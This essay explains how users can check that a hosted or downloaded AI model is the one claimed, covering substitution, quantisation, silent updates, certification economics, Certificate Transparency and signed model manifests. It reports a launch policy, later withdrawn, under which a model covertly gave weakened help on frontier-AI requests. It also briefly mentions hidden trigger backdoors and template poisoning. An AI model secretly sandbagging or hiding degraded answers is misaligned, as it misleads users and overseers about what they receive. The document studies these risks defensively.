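# Who can vouch that an AI model is what it claims to be

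## What it means for a model to be what it claims to be

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a design and a very long list of numbers called weights. The design specifies the multiplications and additions that turn a user's text into a reply. Training sets the weights, which distinguish one model from another of the same design. The organisation that trains and names a model is its developer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's model card, *Kimi K3*, a document that describes the model, its tests and its limits.

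Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Most people instead use hosted models, which run on someone else's computers and answer requests sent over an API, the interface through which one program calls another. A company that runs a model and sells access to it is a host. It may be the model's developer, or it may have downloaded the weights. Routers are marketplaces that pass a user's request to one of several hosts. The best known, OpenRouter, connects to more than 60 hosts and 500 models (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). The user sees only the name of the model they requested and the text that comes back.

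Hosts and developers often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. This makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its behaviour. Substitution is when a host answers with a different model from the one named, or a different version of it, without saying so.

Hashes and signatures, two tools from ordinary software, help check a model's files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key approved the file. Checks depend on a reference value to compare against, either a published hash or a published set of the model's outputs.

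### Four meanings of "the same model"

In the strictest sense, two copies of a model are the same if their files contain the same bytes, and therefore have the same hash. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses a slightly looser criterion for hosted models. It counts a model as unchanged exactly when $\theta_0 = \theta_1$, where $\theta_0$ is the weights at the start and $\theta_1$ is the weights at the time of the check. This is looser because the same weights can be stored in two file formats with different hashes. Both criteria cover only the stored numbers, not what happens to them afterwards.

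Another definition requires the host to perform the same computation as the claimed model, up to numerical noise. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) starts from a full specification of how a host should produce its output: the model's design and weights, the numerical precision, the settings for choosing words, and the seed of the random number generator. The host passes if its output differs from a trusted recomputation only by harmless noise.

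The noise comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum is rounded down, but adding the two 0.004s together first and then adding 1.00 gives 1.01. *LLM-42* (2026) traces the effect in practice to batching. A host processes many users' requests together, the batch size varies with traffic, and the chip orders its additions differently for different sizes. Small differences then build up until the model picks a different token (a word or piece of a word), and the rest of the reply can change as a result. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one input through one model produced 80 different outputs, although the software always took the most probable token and so added no randomness of its own.

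An honest host would therefore fail a word-for-word comparison. Someone has to decide how much deviation to allow, and a more generous tolerance lets more through. Karvonen and colleagues set theirs by running approved configurations on trusted hardware and flagging anything outside the range of those results.

The third meaning ignores the machinery and looks at the answers. For any prompt $x$, a model assigns a probability to every possible reply $y$. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call a host honest if

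$$P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x) \quad \text{for all } x \sim \pi(x),$$

where $P_{spec}$ belongs to the advertised model, $P_{actual}$ to whatever the host really runs, and $\pi$ is the range of prompts the user cares about. A host that reached the same probabilities with other weights would count as honest. For someone who only wants good answers that seems the right attitude. The weak spot is $\pi$. A model with a hidden trigger phrase, on which it behaves badly, passes as long as the phrase lies outside the prompts under consideration.

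The last and loosest meaning is having the same origin. Somebody made *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%* from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 by merging a quarter of its "experts" (blocks of weights that the model uses selectively) and storing the result at 4 bits. This cut the model from about 555 GB to about 422 GB, so it fits on four H200 chips with memory left over to run it. Its bytes and computation both differ from those of Kimi K2.6, and there is no reason to expect exactly the same answers, but it does descend from Kimi K2.6, as its name indicates.

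The stricter meanings mostly imply the looser ones. The same bytes, run the same way, give the same computation, and the same computation gives the same distribution of answers. None of these implications holds in reverse. For example, reordering a network's internal units, and its weights to match, gives a model with a different hash that computes the same function.

### Properties and safety

All four meanings compare a model with another model. Buyers often care more about whether the model has the properties its developer documents, such as a test score or the length of text it can handle. A quantised copy might match every published score even though its bytes differ from the original's. Sometimes the weights are right but the documented score does not apply. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described them as the same underlying model, with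 some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5 for a restricted group of users. The system card, the safety document that came with the launch, reports some results for Mythos 5 without safeguards and others for Fable 5 with them. Anthropic notes each time which of the two it tested. A reader who misses the note could expect Fable 5 to show hacking skills that its safeguards are meant to block.

Confirming a model's identity does not show that it is safe. Microsoft sells access to Grok-4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Nobody doubts which model it is, but Microsoft warns that its own evaluation found it less safe than others it offers through the same channel. Similarly, if a developer's file contains a hidden malicious behaviour, a perfect hash match proves that the user has the malicious file. Establishing identity is still useful because it lets users apply other people's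 findings to their own copy. A safety test of a model applies to a customer's copy only if that copy matches the tested model as closely as the test requires.

### Quantised copies and altered prompts

A host that serves a developer's own quantised release under that release's name is not substituting a different model. Moonshot AI released one model at 4 bits from the outset, and its *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes that model as a "native INT4 quantization model". For the later Kimi K3, NVIDIA reports that Moonshot trained with 4-bit weights in mind from the fine-tuning stage onward, so that the model could adapt to the lower precision.

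VESSL AI's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* is a third-party conversion of Moonshot's model. VESSL labels it honestly, claiming credit for the quantisation and crediting Moonshot with the underlying model. If a host ran this file and called it simply "Kimi K3", it would be substituting by the standard of Cai and colleagues, who count a quantised version as a possible substitute. The test is which file the developer gave the name to, not the number of bits. Where a developer issues several precisions under one name, the host should state which one it runs.

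It is harder to judge whether a model is what it claims to be when the weights are identical but the instructions differ. Hosts and app makers usually put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the user's text. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* records a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models. The company withdrew the line four days later. In March it had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and users complained that the tool had become less intelligent. The company could truthfully tell them that the API was unaffected.

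Sampling settings work on the same weights too. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software picks token $i$ with probability

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a number the host or user sets. Suppose the best candidate leads the runner-up by 2 points. At $T=1$ it is about 7 times as likely, and at $T=0.5$ about 55 times. A fault at this stage can do real damage with every weight in place: Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some English prompts got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in them.

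The definitions disagree about these cases. All of the cases pass if the test is whether the bytes of the weights match. The specification in *DiFR* treats a changed temperature as a violation but a system prompt as part of the input, provided the checker knows it. Chauvin and colleagues count any systematic shift in the answers, including one caused by a system prompt, which seems more useful to an outside user. They also point to three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of Grok with a modified system prompt; xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Still, a chat app with its own standing instructions deceives nobody, whereas a host that sells raw access to a named model and adds undisclosed instructions isn't delivering what the buyer ordered, even if the weights are correct.

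### Names that stay while the model changes

In the reverse case, a silent update, the weights change but the name stays the same. Over two weeks in November 2025, xAI sent a growing share of its users' traffic to preliminary builds of Grok 4.1, in what it called a "silent rollout". The new builds won about 65% of blind comparisons, so users probably gained on average, but they had no way of knowing which model had answered them.

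Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 endpoints (addresses at which a host serves a particular model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Their method cannot distinguish new weights from new chips or software, and no host confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The usual dashboards don't detect such changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that an endpoint can stay "healthy" by every measure of speed and uptime while the model behind it changes.

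It is fine for a name to point to different models over time if the user knows that it does. OpenAI's chat-latest is one such name, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists an update to it on 24 November 2026 and says more will follow. But users cannot always tell such a name from a fixed one by looking at it. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated version, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version whose weights and configuration never change. Even for a fixed version, Anthropic reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around it, which can cause minor differences in behaviour.

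### A weaker model, with notice

Fable 5 also provides an example of requests being openly redirected to a weaker model. According to its launch announcement, classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request at launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user every time. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while offensive cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it.

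By all four meanings, Opus 4.8 is not Fable 5. There is still no substitution, because the label changes along with the model.

But the notice has to reach the person who relies on the answer. Over the API, a flagged request fails unless the customer has opted into a fallback. With a fallback, the response names the model that answered, but Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that a reply streamed word by word may begin directly with Opus 4.8, with no event to mark the switch. The app's programmer can look up what happened in the usage record, but the app's users depend on the programmer to tell them.

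At launch, Anthropic treated requests about building frontier language models differently from other categories. Fable 5 would still answer them itself, but would give deliberately weakened help without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, found the policy in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, which estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made these safeguards visible too. In a defence reprinted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and ship sooner. That is a real engineering consideration, but users would still have received less than the model's name led them to expect, and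 a test of the weights would probably have found nothing wrong. Disclosing the policy deep in a long document is also a poor substitute for telling users when they receive the weakened answer.

### What a host saves, and who can check

The temptation to substitute is easy to compute. Eight bits make a byte, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up:

| Bits per weight | Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights |
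|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 140 GB |
| 8 | 1 | 70 GB |
| 4 | 0.5 | 35 GB |

Lenovo Press advises adding 20% for overhead, which gives 168, 84 and 42 GB. On 80 GB chips such as Nvidia's H100, that means at least three chips, two chips or one. Each conversation in progress also needs working memory, so a host can use the memory it saves on weights to serve more customers at once. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* estimates that storing the weights at 4 bits loses roughly 2 to 5% of accuracy, which few customers would notice in a single conversation. Swapping in a smaller model saves even more memory. A model with 405 billion weights needs 810 GB at 16 bits, nearly six times as much as the 70-billion version.

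Much quantisation is open and sensible. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its recipe *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* covers a machine with 128 GB of memory, which is too little for the 16-bit weights. The program therefore loads the original weights and converts them to 8 bits. Anyone who hashed the original file on that machine would get the correct hash, even though the running model was quantised.

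Most users cannot detect any of this. They can send prompts and read replies, but, as Cai and colleagues observe, they have no access to the weights or the machines. To recompute an answer, they would need hardware that can run the model, and to compare distributions, they would need a trusted copy or a trusted set of outputs. Outsiders cannot download a closed model like Fable 5, so they have only Anthropic's word that it shares its weights with Mythos 5. Users need someone else to vouch for the model, and the host has a stake in the answer because it may save 105 GB on every copy it shrinks without telling them.

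## How publishers earned trust, and how other certifiers lost it

An intermediary stands between a model's developer and its users and vouches for the model. Book publishers have done this for texts for centuries. Their readers had much the same problem as users of a hosted model, because a stranger offered them a text with a famous name on it and they could not see where it came from.

### What an imprint was worth

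The imprint is the line on a title page that names the publisher, usually with a place and a year. It tells the reader who issued the book and is therefore responsible for it. The reader can also assume that the text is the author's, since the publisher dealt with the author and would soon hear about a garbled version. And because the publisher paid for paper and printing before selling any copies, the reader knows that a firm chose this manuscript over others and risked its own name and money on it. The imprint doesn't show that the book is true, since a publisher can accurately reproduce a text that is wrong.

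In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), the historian Adrian Johns describes how authors, printers, booksellers and readers competed for power over the printed page in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century England. Pirates, who printed texts that others held the right to print, could put the correct author and title on a text full of errors. Authorized copies varied too. Johns told Times Higher Education that in this period "printed books were never stable" and that uniform print runs did not exist. A difference between two copies was therefore not proof of piracy. Similarly, getting two different replies to one prompt doesn't prove that an AI model's host is dishonest.

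Reputation alone did not make printed books trustworthy. London's printers and booksellers belonged to a guild, the Stationers' Company. A member who entered a title in its register gained the sole right among members to print it, and the Company's officers could search workshops and seize pirated copies. The state added licensing with an act of 1662, which required official approval before a book was printed and made printers put their names on their books. Parliament mainly wanted to know whom to punish for sedition, but the rule also let readers see who was responsible for misprints. The act lapsed for good in 1695.

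These rules did far more to protect the guild's property and reassure the government than to ensure accuracy. Johns told Rorotoko that the printers' customs were "not necessarily conducive to stabilizing knowledge". Scholars and experimenters had to work together to build on the trade, developing editorial techniques, the scientific journal, the experimental paper and new ways of reading.

Historians disagree about how much a stationer's personal standing, or "credit", contributed to this trust. Johns thinks it mattered a good deal. *Early Modern Herbals and the Book Trade* (2022), a study of printed books about plants, finds the concept of limited use and objects that Johns conflates plagiarism with piracy. That distinction also matters for AI. A host that serves a shrunken model under the developer's name resembles a pirate selling a corrupt text, while a company that presents someone else's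 model as its own resembles a plagiarist, and detecting each requires different evidence. Whatever credit contributed, the imprint was backed by a lot of compulsion, which is a reason to doubt that brand names alone will sort out the market for AI models.

A familiar publisher's name doesn't guarantee trust today either. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its 2026 Digital News Report. Trust in news stood at 37%, a ten-year low, and had fallen in 29 of the markets, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. Presumably few of these people doubt that their newspaper comes from the company on the masthead, yet many don't trust the news. An intermediary for AI models could likewise get every identity right and still have nobody rely on its judgement.

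### When honesty pays

The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in 1970, using second-hand cars. Only sellers know which cars are sound, so buyers offer a price based on the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw. The average gets worse and buyers offer even less, until the market consists mostly of bad cars, or "lemons". His suggested remedies included guarantees, brand names and licensing.

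In 1981 Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out when a brand name is enough to keep a seller honest. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, but they find out afterwards.
2. An honest seller charges more than the product costs to make, so each future sale is worth something to the seller.
3. Cheated buyers stop buying, and other buyers hear about it and stop too.
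4. The seller expects to stay in business and cares about later income.

The seller then stays honest as long as it would lose more future income by cheating than it would gain. This requires a price premium, because a firm that makes no profit on honest sales loses nothing when its customers leave.

Suppose a host earns an honest profit of \$100,000 a year and could save another \$200,000 a year by secretly serving a smaller model. The interest rate is 10%, profits arrive at the start of each year, and customers who discover the fraud all leave at the end of the year. Staying honest is worth \$100,000 now plus later profits worth \$1,000,000 today, or \$1.1 million in total. A host that is certain to be caught would make only \$300,000 by cheating, so it does much better by staying honest.

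Now let $p$ be the chance that customers discover the cheating in any given year, $\pi$ the honest profit, $g$ the yearly gain from cheating and $r$ the interest rate. A host that cheats until someone catches it can expect

$$V_{cheat} = \frac{\pi + g}{1 - \frac{1-p}{1+r}},$$

and honesty is worth more only if

$$p \cdot \frac{\pi}{r} > g.$$

In words, the chance of discovery times the value of the later profits has to exceed the yearly gain. With these numbers the break-even chance is 20%:

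| Yearly chance of discovery | Value of cheating | Value of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | \$300,000 | \$1,100,000 |
| 20% | \$1,100,000 | \$1,100,000 |
| 5% | \$2,200,000 | \$1,100,000 |
| 0% | \$3,300,000 | \$1,100,000 |

At a 5% chance of discovery, cheating is worth twice as much as honesty, even though a host that is caught still loses its entire business. Honesty would be worth more at that detection rate only if the host's honest profit rose above \$400,000 a year, which customers would have to pay for through higher prices. The first premise is the weak one for AI models, because Klein and Leffler's buyers discover bad quality by using the product, but few users would notice quantisation. A host can also shut down and reopen under another name, or may plan to leave the market anyway.

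A certifier also has a reputation to lose, which should keep it honest. But its customers are often the firms it certifies, and they may not want what the public wants.

### The seal that marked worse websites

TRUSTe was the best-known of the organisations that gave privacy seals to websites around the turn of the century. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether its seal indicated that a site was trustworthy. He looked up ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor's automated systems signed up to sites with single-use email addresses, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the sites' programs on virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman also tested the privacy seal of a competitor, BBBOnLine, in the same way.

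| Group | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones do:

$$P(\text{seal} \mid \text{trustworthy}) > P(\text{seal} \mid \text{untrustworthy}).$$

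In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites, so a rational visitor should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal. The result held after controlling for traffic and type of site. It also held among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

Edelman's findings call for some caution because he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he discloses, and SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules permitted. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. At one certified site, a single sign-up produced 485 a week. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true, but a certifier can reject that many applicants and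 still end up with a bad membership if the worst sites are the keenest to apply.

TRUSTe had a financial incentive to certify sites, because they paid it up to \$7,999 a year and rejected applicants paid nothing. It relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. Edelman found a record of only two revocations in ten years, and none of the 3,416 user complaints since January 2003 had led TRUSTe to require any change from a member. TRUSTe's terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

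According to Akerlof, the owner of a brand name has a reason to protect it. TRUSTe seems to have used up its good name instead. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 received a bad rating, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006, though Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. Visitors who learned to trust TRUSTe's seal on Microsoft's and eBay's sites went on to trust it on newer and worse ones. If enough visitors are slow to notice, or never notice, a worthless certificate can stay profitable for years.

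BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Its sites look better in the table, but only three were bad, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. The scheme had a backlog, listed 631 certificates, and eventually closed to new applicants. Careful checking is slow and costs money, which will be a problem for anyone who wants to vouch for thousands of models.

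### Auditors chosen by the polluter

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory picks the auditor and pays the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement, run with the state's regulator. About half of the 473 factories got new rules, and the rest kept the old ones.

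To check how honest audits were under the old system, the researchers had engineers from independent colleges repeat the auditors' measurements without warning. The auditors had reported that 7% of the plants under the old rules were over the legal limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% were. Of the auditors' readings, 73% lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance. Some auditors evidently never took the samples. Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost around 40,000.

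Gujarat's rules were meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. They also had reputations to protect, but their customers were the polluters. Plants that wanted a clean report looked for lenient auditors, so the mechanism that Klein and Leffler describe was working, but it brought business to auditors with a reputation for leniency.

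Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and a common pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

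False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished hardest. Auditors still shaded some of the numbers. At plants under the new rules, 39% of their particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

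The trial introduced the new rules together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Rechecks do little if the auditor still hopes the plant will hire it again, and an auditor on a fixed fee can still take a bribe if nobody rechecks its work. Some separate evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Reported pollution under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations when that pay began, after allowing for trends in both groups, though this comparison over time is weaker evidence than the randomised one.

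This was one trial in one industry, and it had two advantages that an AI auditor may lack. A second engineer could measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading, but a hosted model might change in that time. The regulator also had real power, and in the year before the trial it had utilities disconnected at about one plant in ten.

### The certifier that kept quiet

When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that web address. The browser relies on the company that signed it, called a certificate authority. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, points out that browsers in 2011 accepted around 600 authorities and that any of them could vouch for any site, so the whole system was only as secure as the weakest authority.

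DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had very weak security. An intruder broke into its outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the signing servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, lists 531 false certificates. It treats the list as incomplete because the logs were stored on the compromised servers and the intruder had tampered with them. One certificate covered every address under google.com. An attacker used it to intercept traffic between Google and its users, which could have exposed their email and passwords. Fox-IT found that the attack affected 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

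DigiNotar's staff discovered the break-in on 19 July, after repairing a routine test that had stopped working. They revoked the false certificates they could find, brought in outside experts, and by the end of the month thought they had contained the problem. They did not promptly tell customers or the government. On 28 August a Gmail user asked on a Google forum about a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome also checked certificates for Google's own sites against a reference value that did not depend on DigiNotar, so it could recognise a false one even though a trusted authority had signed it.

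The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, most browser makers did the same, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Yet the risk of ruin had not made DigiNotar careful. It had weak administrator passwords, poor logging and no antivirus protection, although an independent auditor checked it every year against a European standard. A company that expects to be ruined if a break-in is discovered also has a strong reason to hide it, whatever DigiNotar's managers were thinking that summer.

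Users also cannot always punish a certifier without harming themselves. The Google engineer Ben Laurie writes in *Certificate Transparency* that removing DigiNotar stopped the Dutch from buying and selling cars, clearing customs electronically and buying electricity on the international market. Comodo, which had about a quarter of the market, suffered a similar attack in March 2011 and survived. ENISA suggests that authorities of that size may be too large to fail. A dominant marketplace for AI models could be protected in the same way.

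### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency's own history, *Our Story*, presents the project as a response to the DigiNotar attack and similar ones. Google's engineers proposed putting all certificates in transparency logs instead of trying to make every authority trustworthy. A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which later tampering shows. Browsers refuse certificates that are not in a log, and owners of web addresses watch the logs for certificates they never ordered.

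The log's operator does not have to be honest, because of a structure called a Merkle tree. Suppose a log holds four certificates with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$. The operator hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results together, which gives a single value called the root:

$$R = H(H(h_1, h_2),\, H(h_3, h_4)).$$

Changing any certificate changes $R$. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies $h_4$ and $H(h_1,h_2)$. Anyone can combine these with $h_3$ and check whether the result equals $R$. Even with a million certificates in the log, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. A similar list of hashes proves that today's log contains all of yesterday's. The operator signs each root, so if it shows different people different versions of the log, they can prove it by comparing the signed roots they received. Laurie considers this comparison the hard part.

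Authorities refused to wait for a full proof before issuing each certificate, since synchronising a log's copies could take hours or days. The engineers settled for a signed timestamp, the log's promise to include the certificate within a set period. A dishonest operator could use that period to delay exposure. Laurie responded by requiring timestamps from at least two logs, so that an attacker would have to control both as well as the authority.

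According to the technical standard, the RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency*, the logs let interested parties detect false certificates but do not prevent them, so they help only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the authority Fina CA issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) records that the company learned of them through reports to its vulnerability programme and a mailing list, about a year and a half after the first was issued. Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse. Ordinary users will not be reading logs if even a specialist security firm can overlook certificates for one of its own best-known addresses.

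Transparency raises $p$, the chance of discovery in the numerical example, without changing the penalty. This is usually a cheaper way to make cheating unprofitable than raising the penalty, and developers can apply it to model files too.

### Five tests for an intermediary

Earned trust is reliance on an intermediary because of its record and because of what it would lose by vouching falsely. These cases suggest five tests of whether an intermediary deserves it:

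1. **It can check.** It has the access, skill and money to test the claim itself. For a hosted model, that means access to the machine or to a trusted copy of the model, because the host's own description is the thing in doubt.
2. **Its name is on the claim.** A user can point to a definite statement, such as "this host served these weights on this date", and to the body that made it. A general seal of quality is too vague to be wrong.
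3. **It loses by being wrong.** The loss has to exceed what the intermediary earns or saves by vouching carelessly, and the people it misleads must be able to leave.
4. **It is independent of those it vouches for.** They neither choose it nor decide its pay, and it does not need them as customers next year.
5. **It corrects errors in public.** It reports its own failures promptly, and outsiders can find them even when it would rather they didn't.

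The evidence for the tests is uneven. A randomised trial supports independence, though it combined independence with rechecking and better pay. The case for public correction rests mostly on DigiNotar, which could check its own certificates, signed each one and had its whole business at stake. Publishers would get a mixed score, since they were free to turn a manuscript down but make money from the books they publish and are hardly neutral judges of them.

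That freedom disappears when an AI lab serves its own model, because the lab is both author and publisher. Johns's book includes a precedent. The sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe printed his observations on a press at his own castle and delivered them by hand to noblemen and universities, as The Austin Chronicle's *The Nature of the Book* recounts. His readers could trust that they had Tycho's text, but no separate firm had risked its money on it. Customers who buy model access directly from the developer are in a similar position. No middleman can swap the model, and the developer has a valuable reputation to protect, but nobody outside the company has checked what it is serving.

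Tycho's readers had an advantage over that customer because they kept their copies and could compare two of them years later. The user of a hosted model keeps only its replies, and the developer can change the model at any time.

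## Checking a downloaded model with hashes and signatures

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has every byte of it, so they can hash each file and compare the result with the hash the developer published. This is the strictest test of whether the two copies are identical. The hard part is getting a correct copy of the published hash, because an intruder who replaces a file on a website can usually replace the hash next to it too. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a recorded hash shows only that the bytes haven't changed since someone recorded it, and they may already have been wrong at that point.

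Developers can deal with this by signing the hashes. The full procedure goes like this:

1. The developer hashes every file in the release.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a single document, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It records the signature in a public transparency log.
5. After downloading, the user checks who signed the manifest and whether the signature is valid, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

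*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises developers to sign a model as soon as they have made it. It advises users to check the signature right after downloading the model, and ideally again just before loading it into memory, since someone could alter the files while they are stored on disk.

### Why a model needs a manifest

A released model is a folder containing weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the tokens the model works with. The weights of a large model fill several files. A developer could sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that people could then mix signed files that don't belong together. An attacker could pair this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and the model would produce nonsense even though every signature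 was valid. Signing a single archive of all the files avoids this problem, but then a user who needs only some of the files has to download and hash all of them.

One signature on a manifest covers the whole combination of files. Each file still has its own hash, so computers can hash the files in parallel, and a user who needs only one of several file formats in the folder can check just the files in that format.

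Suppose a model consists of two weight files and a tokenizer, each three bytes long. As a toy hash, take the first byte, multiply by 31, add the next byte and keep the last three digits, then do the same with the third byte. The second weight file contains the bytes 90, 3 and 77. The first step gives 90 × 31 + 3 = 2,793, which leaves 793. The second gives 793 × 31 + 77 = 24,660, which leaves 660. Now somebody changes the 3 to a 4:

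| File | Published bytes | Hash in the manifest | Downloaded bytes | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights-1 | 12, 200, 60 | 792 | 12, 200, 60 | 792 |
| weights-2 | 90, 3, 77 | 660 | 90, **4**, 77 | **691** |
| tokenizer | 5, 18, 140 | 503 | 5, 18, 140 | 503 |

The hash of weights-2 doesn't match, so the model fails the check. The attacker could change the hash in the manifest to 691, but then the developer's signature would no longer match the manifest. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with another key, but this works only on users who don't check whose key signed it.

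An attacker can alter a file without changing its toy hash, which a real hash must prevent. If the attacker also lowers the last byte from 77 to 46, the calculation gives 794 × 31 + 46 = 24,660, and the hash is 660 again. SHA-256, the function most signing tools use, has $2^{256}$ possible results, and nobody has published a practical way to make an altered file match a given hash.

The manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates, the text that software wraps around a user's prompt, and through other small files that publishers tend to treat as editable. It finds that signing the weights alone does nothing to stop this attack. Signing the whole release, and checking all of it when the model runs, blocks the attack completely.

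Hashing a model is fairly quick. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports timings from a server with 128 virtual processors. The method splits large files into 1 GB pieces, hashes the pieces in parallel and then hashes the list of results. The 30 GB folder of Llama 3.1 8B took about a second. Llama 3.1 405B, at 2,276 GB, took 32 minutes, mostly because it did not fit in the machine's memory and had to be read from disk. Signing added about half a second, and checking the signature about 6 milliseconds. An ordinary laptop would be slower, but the wait is probably acceptable after a download that took hours.

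### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for these signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a detached signature, stored in a separate file beside the model, so the developer doesn't have to alter or repackage the model. The format works for any type of model file. The signature file contains the manifest, the signature over it, and what a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate or a log entry.

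OMS leaves the choice of key to the developer, and the choice determines what the user has to find out beforehand:

| How the developer signs | What the user must know in advance | Who else the user relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key pair | The developer's public key | Whoever supplied that key |
| Certificate | The certificate to trust and the name it should carry | The authority that issued it |
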